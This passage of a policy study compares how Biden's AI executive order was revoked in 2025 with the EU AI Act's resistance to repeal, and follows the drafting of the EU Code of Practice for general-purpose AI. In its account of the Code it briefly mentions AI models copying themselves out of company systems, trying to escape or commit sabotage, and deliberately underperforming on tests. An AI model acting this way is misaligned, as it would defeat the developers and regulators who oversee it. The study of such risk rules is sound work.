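Biden's legal authority was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets presidents collect information from industry for national defence. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, such models. These companies had to disclose their training plans, who held the model weights (the parameters that make up the trained model), how they protected both, and the results of red-teaming (adversarial testing). Until the standards agency NIST had written guidance on such tests, companies had to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events and self-replication.

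The order required companies to report the results of any tests they ran, but it did not require them to run tests or give Commerce the power to delay a release. The Defense Production Act punishes wilful refusal to supply information with up to a year in prison or a fine of up to $10,000, which on its own was too small to deter a company the size of Google.

The order's general reporting threshold was 10^26 operations, but it was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. In this one respect the order went further than the Act, which covers only general-purpose models. A specialised biology model could be quite dangerous even if it could do little else.

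The order also required anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second to report its location and capacity. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in just under 12 days. Real training is slower, but the government would know where someone could train a reportable model. A separate provision required Commerce to propose rules making American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. That provision relied on a different legal authority, the national emergency over cyberattacks, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*.

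All these thresholds were provisional, because Biden told Commerce to define its own and update them regularly. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports a standing quarterly requirement. It kept the thresholds of 10^26 for training runs and 10^20 for clusters, but covered only clusters with faster internal networks than the order had specified. The rule was still a proposal when Biden left office. A final rule would have been somewhat harder to undo than the order, since Commerce would have needed another rule to repeal it.

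The AI Safety Institute had an even weaker legal basis, because no statute created it, set its tasks or guaranteed it a budget. Members of both parties introduced bills in 2024 to give it a legal foundation, but Congress passed none of them. The order gave NIST 270 days to produce guidelines on testing, and the institute did much of this work. The institute couldn't compel a company to hand over a model, and it gained early access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 through voluntary agreements.

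### Undoing the order

Presidents can amend or revoke earlier orders "by simply issuing new ones", the political scientist Sharece Thrower writes in the Yale Journal on Regulation. A president doesn't have to consult anyone or give reasons. Trump did this on 20 January 2025 with an order titled "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

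Revoking the executive order did not undo everything. NIST's published guidance remained available, and the AI Safety Institute remained until officials decided its future. The Defense Production Act also remained law, so another president, or the same one after a change of mind, could restore the reporting requirement as quickly as it had been removed.

### Undoing the Act

Repealing the systemic-risk regime takes three institutions. Only the Commission can propose the repeal, though Parliament and the Council can ask it to. Parliament then has to pass the proposal, normally by a majority of the votes cast. The Council has to approve it by a qualified majority, at least 55% of the member states (15 of the 27) with at least 65% of the EU's population. Governments in the Council can change the proposal against the Commission's wishes only if they are unanimous.

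Any 13 states can therefore block a repeal in the Council, because only 14 would be left. A smaller group can block it if it includes at least four states and represents more than 35% of the EU's population, which means more than 157 million of the roughly 449 million people living there at the start of 2024. Abstaining has the same effect as voting no.

| States that refuse to support a repeal | Population | Share of EU | Can they block it? |
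|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Spain, Netherlands, Belgium | 162 million | 36% | Yes, narrowly |
| Spain, Poland, Netherlands, Belgium, Sweden | 126 million | 28% | No |
| The eight largest states apart from Germany, France and Italy | 166 million | 37% | Yes |
| The 13 smallest states | 43 million | 10% | Yes, by number of states |

The first coalition is plausible because Spain brokered the two-tier compromise and Germany has the largest population. But Germany, France and Italy objected to binding rules in November 2023. If all three supported a repeal, the defenders would need Spain, Poland, Romania, the Netherlands, Belgium, Czechia, Portugal and Sweden, or a similarly broad group. Without Sweden, they would represent 34.6% of the EU's population, just short of what they need to block the repeal.

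The same arithmetic would have helped the opponents in 2023. France, Germany and Italy have 47% of the EU's population, so they needed only one more government, even Malta's, to block the whole Act. A blocking minority can stop changes to the law, and in 2023 the rules for GPAI would have been a change. Once those rules were law, the three governments needed 12 others to remove them.

These hurdles make outright repeal unlikely, but they do less to prevent partial cuts. Governments that support the systemic-risk regime may still accept a delay or a narrower duty in exchange for something else they want. The procedure can also move quickly when the institutions agree. The Act took more than three years from proposal to publication, while the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended it, took under eight months to pass through the same three institutions.

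### What the Commission can change alone

Article 51 empowers the Commission to change the threshold by delegated act, and requires it to do so when the figure no longer reflects the state of the art. The law gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of reasons for a change. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware lets more developers pass any fixed threshold, including many well behind the leaders, which is a reason to raise it. The Commission could therefore defend a move in either direction on technical grounds. If it raised the threshold to 10^26, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would leave the class unless the Commission showed that its capabilities were high enough.

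Parliament or the Council can veto a delegated act, normally within three months, but a Council veto takes a qualified majority. Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and Belgium could together block a law that repealed the regime. To stop the Commission from raising the threshold by delegated act until few models qualified, they would need the support of 11 more governments or a majority of all members of Parliament. A court might annul a threshold that clearly ignored the state of the art, but a lawsuit would be slow.

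This discretion can also help the experts. The Commission could lower the threshold, add tests of dangerous capabilities to the criteria, or designate a model that a hostile Council would not have designated. Under Recital 111, the AI Office is to consult scientists, industry, civil society and other experts on thresholds, which gives frontier-risk experts a regular opportunity to advise it. In the United States, the Commerce Department had similar freedom to redefine the order's thresholds, so delegation alone does not distinguish the two systems.

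The Commission has already used guidelines to settle a point that the Act left vague. The Act defines a GPAI model by its "significant generality" but gives no number. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission chose 10^23 operations, together with the ability to generate language or turn text into images or video, as an indication that a model qualifies. Under the guidelines, some models below the line may still qualify and some above it may not. By choosing this figure, the Commission largely decided which developers would have to follow the rules, without a vote by ministers or MEPs.

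Outsiders have even less control over staffing and timing. The Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise GPAI developers, so a national regulator that thinks the AI Office is too lenient cannot take over a case. The Act also sets no minimum number of staff and no deadline for answering an alert from the Panel, so it does little to prevent enforcement from gradually weakening.

### What research on durability predicts

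The main study of how long executive orders last is Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017). She used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, on orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. Her theory is that how long an order lasts depends partly on fixed features of the order and partly on the later political climate. For example, an order signed while the other party controls part of Congress should be more moderate and so last longer. Thrower has since written that executive orders are less durable than laws or regulations.

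Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, corrected Thrower's data and extended them to January 2021, covering nearly 6,500 orders. Presidents had never revoked 74% of the non-ceremonial orders. The average order had an 11% chance of being revoked in the next presidential term, and that chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the opposing party. When they reran Thrower's analysis, most of its results changed size or direction depending on which control variables they included. The effect of disagreement between presidents was the most robust.

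The effects of an executive order that sells land, moves troops or releases secrets are hard to reverse, so later presidents gain less by revoking it. Presidents revoked 21% of such orders and 30% of the others. Biden's AI order mostly set up reporting and guidance, which a successor can simply stop.

Lowande and Poznansky's published estimates allow a rough forecast for the AI order. Biden signed it while Republicans held the House, and the next president was a Republican whose party controlled both chambers. Given those facts, and assuming the order's effects were easy to reverse, the simplest version of their model, without control variables, gives a 20% chance of revocation in the next term. The chance would have been 28% if Democrats had held both chambers in 2023.

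The general pattern, which suggested that the order would survive, is a poor guide to this case because the data include thousands of orders that no later president cared about, while the Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal this one by name. New presidents do target particular orders. According to *Between Two Fires*, a study of how presidents change earlier orders, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's in 2017. *Between Two Fires* also argues that cancelling an order takes less work than rewriting it, since agencies have to negotiate any new text. Trump would therefore have needed a good reason to edit the order rather than cancel it.

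Lowande and Poznansky argue that new offices with their own work tend to outlast the presidents who created them. If they are right, the institute should have been harder to remove than the reporting rules. One of their examples, an environmental justice office, had survived opposition from two later presidents, but Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025, a day after he revoked the AI order.

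The classic argument about the EU is the "joint-decision trap", which the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf described in 1988. When a central policy needs the agreement of nearly all the member governments, any government that benefits from it can prevent change, so the policy continues even if most governments would no longer adopt it. Scharpf's main European example was agricultural policy, which went on producing expensive surpluses long after its faults were obvious. Changing the AI Act needs only a qualified majority, so the trap should be weaker, but defenders of the systemic-risk regime can still block its repeal, and critics can block a new law to strengthen it if models outgrow it.

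Gravey and Jordan (2016), in *Does the European Union have a reverse gear?*, tested whether EU policy is that hard to cut. They chose 19 environmental laws that governments or the Commission had openly targeted between 1992 and 2014, and compared their successive versions across 47 reforms. For each reform, they recorded whether legislators had expanded, kept or cut the law and its individual instruments, such as a pollution limit or a duty to inform the public.

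Legislators had cut something in 16 of the 19. But cuts were less common overall than either expansion or no change, and 28 of the 33 kinds of cut were to instruments rather than whole laws. The 2006 revision of the bathing water law removed 26 instruments and added ten, leaving only six of the originals, while the rules on shipping waste lost four instruments and gained 30 over two decades.

If the AI Act follows this pattern, we should expect amendments that trim or postpone particular duties, leave the systemic-risk regime in place, and perhaps add something new in the same package. The comparison is imperfect because many of the environmental laws had been in force for decades, whereas the AI duties had not yet begun. Gravey and Jordan suggest that voters may not notice cuts to environmental policy because its benefits are diffuse and long-term. This applies even more to protection against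 disasters that have never happened, so the AI Act may be easier to cut in this respect.

Their study also excludes administrative capacity and enforcement procedures because changes in these are hard to interpret without knowing each country well. Lenschow and colleagues (2020) likewise find that EU environmental policy resists outright dismantling, and they advise researchers to look for subtler shifts in implementing measures and enforcement. For the AI Act, that means watching the threshold, the AI Office's staffing and its response to the Panel's alerts, all of which the Commission can change without amending the law.

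## 2025: the United States reverses course

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued. It was item 59 on the list of 78 orders and memoranda revoked by Executive Order 14148 (Federal Register, 2025). The opening section of Executive Order 14148 criticises diversity programmes, immigration and climate policy but doesn't mention AI, so it gives no specific reason for revoking the AI order.

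Trump revoked Biden's order through order 14148, according to the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which includes a letter from Trump to the Speaker of the House. A second order, number 14179 of 23 January, refers to Biden's order as already revoked. It set out what officials should do about the actions agencies had taken under Biden's order. Trump himself later credited the revocation to order 14179 in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a December order aimed at state AI laws.

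### What the January orders ended

The Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set out a new policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Three White House officials had to review all the work done under Biden's order, and agency heads had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered that policy. Where this would take time, agency heads had to grant every exemption the law allowed in the meantime. The three officials had 180 days to write an action plan. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda, which covered how federal agencies use and buy AI, according to Akin's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

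Developers' duty to report their training plans, security and test results depended directly on Biden's order. Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that the revocation halted it immediately. Other effects were less clear. Lawyers at Hunton Andrews Kurth wrote in the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* that it was unclear which work begun under the order had to stop.

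Their uncertainty makes sense, because the revocation left agencies' existing rules, guidance and agreements in place. Even the national emergency over cyberattacks, which Biden had used for his proposal on foreign cloud customers, stayed in effect. Over the following months, officials had to decide separately what to do with most of the old policy.

### The rule that Commerce never finished

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) was the Commerce Department's draft rule on quarterly reports. It rested on the Defense Production Act as well as on Biden's order, so Commerce could probably have chosen to finish it. The Institute for Law & AI had expected the reporting requirements to last unless a new administration scrapped the proposal. It pointed out that the rule would carry civil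 and criminal penalties, whereas voluntary commitments let companies decide what to share and when.

Commerce doesn't seem to have formally withdrawn the rule. In September 2025 it was still on the department's agenda at the "final rule stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* (2026), which summarizes a later agenda, lists it as neither pending nor withdrawn, but this is weak evidence either way because the summary covers only rules that affect international trade. Developers don't have to comply with a proposed rule, so leaving it unfinished had the same practical effect as withdrawing it.

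Commerce had more trouble with a rule it had already issued, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which controlled exports of advanced AI chips. Hunton's lawyers thought the rule rested at least partly on Biden's order. In May, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce the rule and dismissed Biden's AI policies as "ill-conceived and counterproductive". A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that this announcement was itself a rule that by law had to be submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury therefore considered the Diffusion Rule still legally in effect, but its status as a formal rule had not stopped Commerce from declining to enforce it for a year.

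### Vance in Paris

On 11 February Vice President JD Vance presented the new approach at the AI Action Summit in Paris. According to The Spectator's transcript, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities: keeping American AI the global standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI and ensuring that workers benefit. Severe risks were not among them. But he also said this didn't mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", as quoted in Hodges's *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reported that more than 60 countries signed a joint statement at the summit, but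 the United States did not.

The speech had no legal force, and much of it was aimed at Europe. Adamson and Madhani (2025) called it a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. Kraus (2025) writes in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the Trump administration also lobbied against putting the AI Act into effect. This makes the EU a less independent comparison. If the EU later weakened its rules, American pressure could be part of the reason, along with European politics.

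### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and announced its new purpose. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". But much of the institute's role would stay the same. CAISI would remain within NIST, write guidelines, make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) also reported that testing and guidance would continue, with more attention to the potential of commercial AI.

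The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had argued that abolishing the institute would leave a vacuum, and had predicted that the institute would at least be renamed. After the announcement, MacKenzie wrote for the group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the change continued the institute's core mission. This is mostly right about the testing, but it omits two changes that matter to frontier-risk experts.

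One difference is the choice of risks. Biden's order had listed evading human control among its examples of dangerous capabilities. Lutnick told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", a list that omits loss of control. The words "such as" leave CAISI room to test for it, but it is hard to demonstrate a risk that may not appear until models are more capable. The only covert behaviour Lutnick mentioned was in AI systems from foreign adversaries.

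CAISI now also had to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". An office that Biden had set up to make AI safer might now end up opposing the AI Act. This is close to what Hacker calls conversion, because officials kept an existing institution and gave part of it a new purpose.

Lutnick didn't mention the 2024 testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and he gave no figures for staff or budget. The agreements had never depended on Biden's order, so revoking it did not end them. By May 2026, CAISI had agreements with five frontier developers, according to Tech Jack Solutions, a trade site that is not a very strong source for the number.

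### The Action Plan of July

The AI Action Plan, as quoted by Kraus, called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Its recommendations included removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies. This was a bigger loss for people concerned with AI's present social effects than for frontier-risk experts, because none of the three topics was central to the experts' case.

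The plan also kept support for AI evaluations, which frontier-risk experts had promoted. Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan* lists "building an AI evaluations ecosystem" among the plan's main initiatives, along with cutting regulation.

Trump's objections to Biden's AI policy went beyond safety rules. In January he had left in place Biden's order on energy and data centres. Frazier (2025) suggested at the time, in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, that he may have done so because he wanted the industry to grow. On 23 July he revoked that order too, according to a note to the US Code in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

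| Part of the old policy | What happened | Did it fall with the order? |
|---|---|---|
| Duties to report on powerful models and large computing clusters | Ended | Yes, in January |
| Proposed rule on quarterly reports | Left unfinished | No, Commerce chose not to finish it |
| AI Safety Institute | Renamed CAISI, with some new tasks | No, Lutnick changed it in June |
| Voluntary testing agreements | Kept, as far as is known | No, they never depended on it |
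| The institute's staff | Unclear | No, the order's end did not close the institute |
| NIST's guidance | Kept, with cuts proposed | No, the cuts came from the July plan |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Unenforced since May | No, Commerce stopped enforcing it |

### Did the experts' influence collapse?

The federal government reversed its binding AI rules on 20 January 2025, ending both continuing reporting duties. States kept passing their own AI laws, although Congress considered blocking most of them.

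The indicator for what the rules demand didn't change, because Biden's order had never required independent testing before release. But the government lost its right to see the results of developers' own tests. It could still see whatever developers chose to share.

Capacity and enforcement are harder to score. The penalties for not reporting ended along with the reporting duties, but the government kept an office, CAISI, that could test models. Without staff numbers from before and after June 2025, outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI could examine as many models as its predecessor. If it had the same tasks but half the staff, its capacity would have declined seriously, and the June announcement would not show this.

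Experts' access to decisions probably fell, though the evidence is mostly about who gained access. David Sacks, the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, was one of the three officials in charge of the review and the action plan. Bloomberg Government described him as a venture capitalist and longtime critic of tech regulation. Lutnick made CAISI "industry's primary point of contact" in government and announced no similar role for independent experts. But the experts' position under Biden had been informal. RAND's part in drafting the 2023 order, for instance, depended on officials who could leave when Biden did.

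There is little sign that developers changed their practices. Commerce had never been able to delay a release, so revoking the order did not unblock any. The White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from over a dozen companies, according to Covington's *The White House Sets Forth Vision for AI Procurement and Deployment* (2025), and these did not depend on the order either. "Collapse" therefore fairly describes what happened to the binding rules, and perhaps to access, but not to testing. Some of the other losses look small only because the experts had won few binding measures.

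### Why it happened

The change of party best explains the timing. Republicans had promised in July 2024 to repeal Biden's order, and Trump repealed it on his first day, along with 66 other executive orders. Kraus adds that some Republicans regard "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. In April 2025, for example, Senator Ted Cruz accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with Biden-era censorship about race and gender. Frontier-risk experts were mostly asking for something else, but Biden had put civil rights and model testing in the same order, so attacks on the civil rights provisions easily spread to the testing provisions.

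Party differences can't explain everything, however. Trump had issued two orders on AI in his first term, which among other things set principles for its safe and trustworthy use by government. Other countries were also losing interest in AI safety. Kraus points out that France turned against binding rules for general-purpose models in 2023, well before Trump's return, and that Britain also refused to sign the Paris statement.

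In *Existential Risk*, a thesis on the AI safety movement in the United States and China, Kalish (2025) blames competition between great powers for the movement's loss of influence. Kalish argues that the movement had many of the features of an epistemic community, but that governments sidelined it when its aims conflicted with their ideas of power and technological dominance. There is plenty of evidence that competition mattered. In late 2024 a congressional advisory commission recommended racing for highly capable AI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model set off record losses in the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia, and one influential Trump donor called the model "AI's Sputnik moment".

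But Biden had competed with China too. He expanded controls on chip exports while requiring developers to report their safety tests, so rivalry alone doesn't force a government to choose between competition and safety reporting. The Republican promise also came months before the shock over R1, and Kalish's case studies end in 2024. I therefore think competition is a weak explanation of why the order was revoked when it was, but it explains fairly well which work survived. Testing for cyber and biological threats and studying adversaries' models are useful to a government that wants to win a technological race.

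Industry access explains some of the same pattern. Kraus thinks lobbying helped to move the debate away from risks, and that AI's growing profits made the lobbying more persuasive. Sacks's appointment also put someone sympathetic to deregulation at the centre of the review. But the companies didn't want to scrap every existing policy. The Institute for Law & AI read the public comments on the reporting rule and thought a court challenge unlikely, and MacKenzie counted industry groups among the AI Safety Institute's supporters. Voluntary testing without binding duties is roughly what one would expect if the large developers got their way. One would also expect it from a Republican administration that disliked regulation but cared about national security, so the outcome alone doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

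Leicht helps to explain why so few people defended the old policy. Politicians had less need for experts to explain AI and no longer saw them as neutral. Many experts had taken sides over SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI safety that the governor vetoed in 2024, and an aide could easily look up their positions. Leicht also thinks the experts lacked the usual ways to make up for not being seen as neutral. Voters told pollsters they favoured safety rules but ranked other issues far higher. Democrats had not campaigned on AI safety and barely responded to Vance's speech. That left a quiet deal between the parties, which works best for cheap proposals, and many safety proposals are costly.

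Such a gradual loss of standing can't explain a reversal on a single day, but the change of party fits it well. Trump had a motive to revoke the order, and doing so had few downsides for him.

If a change of party was the main cause of the US reversal, European law might well protect the experts' gains, because no single election replaces the Commission, the Council and Parliament together. Competition, lobbying and the experts' fading novelty are not unique to the United States, so the slower-decline hypothesis becomes more likely if they were the main causes.

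### What experts can do when governments aren't interested

Leicht warns experts against "poisoned wins", rules that do little for safety but let opponents blame the whole movement for them. He counts pressing for the strictest enforcement of Europe's surviving safety rules as an example. He also thinks relabelling safety as security will fail unless the proposals themselves change.

Whittlestone is more optimistic about making progress in the meantime. Experts can try to raise interest by making better arguments to politicians or the public. They can also design policies that reduce AI risks while genuinely serving another goal, which is close to Leicht's demand for a real change of agenda. For example, a government that wants economic growth might support AI for vaccine development, which would also help against engineered pathogens, and one worried about national security might pay for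 better monitoring of AI capabilities. Finally, experts can have proposals ready for when an accident or a surprising new capability renews politicians' interest.

CAISI is some evidence for the second approach, since testing survived under an administration that disliked the word "safety". It also shows the approach's drawback, because the tests Lutnick singled out were those that already made sense as national security, and loss of control dropped off the list. Whittlestone's advice to prepare for renewed interest also looks sensible, because worries about AI and cybersecurity seem to have prompted the same administration's June 2026 order on frontier models, as Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* describes.

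## September 2024 to August 2025: experts write the EU Code of Practice

While Trump's officials were dismantling Biden's order, the EU was still working out the details of its AI Act, which Article 56 had left to codes of practice. The first code, published on 10 July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few developers whose models are in the systemic-risk class. Legislators had rejected most of the requirements for developers that frontier-risk experts requested in 2023, but several of those experts wrote the code.

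### Who wrote it

The AI Office appointed independent experts to lead four working groups, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). The Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) lists the criteria for choosing the 13 chairs and vice-chairs: expertise, experience, independence (including having no financial interests), and a mix of genders and countries.

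Nine chairs and vice-chairs wrote the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch MEP, the group on governance. The vice-chairs included Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which researches advanced AI, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had helped set up Britain's AI Safety Institute. Not all nine were frontier-risk experts, but such experts had never before held so many of the drafting posts for a European rule.

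Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), while the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) puts the number at over 1,000. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, the first draft 354 and the second 336. Participants had only two weeks to comment on the first draft, from 14 to 28 November 2024 (European Commission, 2024), and until 15 January to comment on the second, which came out in December. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said the feedback was improving the text but called the timetable "insane".

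The chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the Code led separate workshops for developers. CEPIS's *European Commission Publishes First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* mentions one held before the first draft came out. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that this gave large companies a structural advantage over civil society. Such meetings are useful because developers know best which tests they can run and what those tests cost, but developers also have the most to gain from persuading the chairs and vice-chairs that a test is impractical. The chairs also met MEPs and representatives of the member states.

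The experts' role in writing the Code is the strongest result so far, in either the EU or the United States, on the fourth measure, experts' access to decisions. RAND's role in Biden's order was informal and became public only through press reports, whereas the experts who wrote the Code put their names on its cover. But their appointments were temporary, and the Commission and the member states still had to accept the text.

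### How the text changed

The second draft had 19 commitments for developers of systemic-risk models, the third had 16, and the final chapter has ten. Some of the reduction came from merging commitments, such as those on analysing risks and collecting evidence. The drafters also dropped the "key performance indicators", which would have let the AI Office track whether developers were carrying out each measure. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) said that sharper reporting commitments would replace them.

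The table follows four provisions through the drafts.

| Provision | Earlier drafts | Final text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risks | Six named risks in the first draft | Four named risks, plus any others the developer identifies | Weaker on discrimination, clearer on automated research |
| External evaluation | "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" | "adequately qualified independent external evaluators", with two exceptions | Clearer, but weaker because of the exceptions |
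| Incident reporting | A separate commitment in the second draft | Deadlines of two to 15 days | Clearer, and stricter than the Act |
| Security | A minimum level on a scale devised by RAND | Protection against attackers whom the Code describes | Clearer, and about as strict |

#### The list of risks

The first draft named six risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; manipulation; automated AI research; and large-scale discrimination, as DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2024) and Mondaq's *European AI Office Publishes First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describe. By the third draft, the compulsory list had shrunk. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based a template for companies mainly on the third draft, and the template covers only the first four risks. The final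 chapter lists the same four.

Automated AI research became part of the definition of loss of control, which now includes models "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems". This mostly makes the list clearer, but a company could use AI to speed up its research enormously while people stayed in charge, and a separate heading would fit that case better than "loss of control".

Discrimination dropped off the list of named risks. Developers must now consider discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and the environment when they look for further risks. They have to assess discrimination fully only if they conclude that it is a systemic risk.

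#### External evaluation

The first draft required "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office or outside evaluators, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*.

The final text is far more precise. Evaluators must be independent of the developer in finances, operations and management. They must get enough time and suitable access. The guideline for most tests is at least 20 business days, and access can include a version of the model with few safeguards. The text no longer lists the AI Office among the suggested testers.

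A developer can skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when it searches early, for example through a public call, and finds nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The second is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk, and there must be no other reason to think it riskier. The second exception would cover a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model but not usually a new flagship model, which companies release because it is more capable.

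The exception for a lack of qualified evaluators is the more worrying one, because a shortage could let developers regularly release models without outside testing and still follow the Code.

#### Incidents

The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code turns this into deadlines that run from the moment a developer learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
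- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or a model copying itself out of the company's systems
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

The developer then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Near misses do not trigger a deadline, so if a developer stopped a model just before it copied itself, the AI Office might learn of it only through a later report.

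#### Security

The third draft required developers to reach at least the third of RAND's five security levels. The final text instead describes the attackers they must protect against, a group roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. RAND describes the attackers that its third level should stop in similar terms. Developers must also protect against insiders, which the Code defines to include AI models that try to escape or commit sabotage.

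Developers can replace most of the listed precautions with others that achieve the same goal. They don't have to protect a model if anyone can already download a more capable one, since a thief would gain little. The Code is vaguer about foreign intelligence services. Developers must defend against "other expected threat actors", so each developer would have to decide whether a government was likely to try to steal its model.

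### From identifying a risk to releasing a model

Each developer must finalise a Safety and Security Framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market. This document sets out how the developer will assess risks and how much risk it will accept. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, describes the assessment that follows.

1. The developer starts with the four named risks and looks for others. It then writes scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm.
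2. It gathers evidence from research and past incidents and tests the model. The testers have to draw out the model's full abilities and allow for the possibility that it deliberately underperforms.
3. It works out how the model could cause each kind of harm, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate".
4. It compares the results with the limits in its Framework. For the four named risks, these limits are measurable tiers based on capability, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The developer must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail.
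5. If each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, the developer can release the model. If not, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and keep the model off the market or restrict it as necessary.
6. By the time of release, it sends the AI Office a Model Report with its reasons, its test results and any available reports from outside evaluators.

Suppose a developer's middle tier for biological risk covers models that help trained scientists make a pathogen, and its top tier covers models that help people with no training. The developer tests a new model and places it in the middle tier. Outside evaluators then find that with better prompting the model comes close to the top tier. The safety margin has to allow for abilities that tests miss, so the developer can no longer rely on the gap between the tiers. It adds filters for dangerous requests and pays people to try to get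 round them. If the filters hold, it can release the model. Otherwise it has to keep working or restrict access.

The developer decides how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards it as critical that developers define their limits beforehand, so that they cannot simply adjust them when deciding whether to release a model. A developer can still revise its Framework between models, as long as it records how and why and shows the AI Office the new version within five business days. So a company under commercial pressure could loosen its limits, but the AI Office would find out.

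The AI Office also has no veto over releases. The Model Report is due on the day of release, and a developer acting in good faith can send the full version up to 15 business days later if it provides an interim report. By the time officials have read the developer's reasons for releasing a model, people will probably be using it. The Code still goes further than the Act, which sets no limit on acceptable risk, because it requires a developer to set its own limit and promise not to release a model that exceeds it.

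After release, the developer must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable models, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. It may not take legal action against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. It must update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or a better model is about to replace them.

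### What 76 experts had recommended

A survey published during the drafting gives an independent list of what specialists wanted. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts to rate 27 measures against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. When the experts picked the ten measures they thought would work best together, almost two-thirds included outside audits of models before release. At least 91% considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible.

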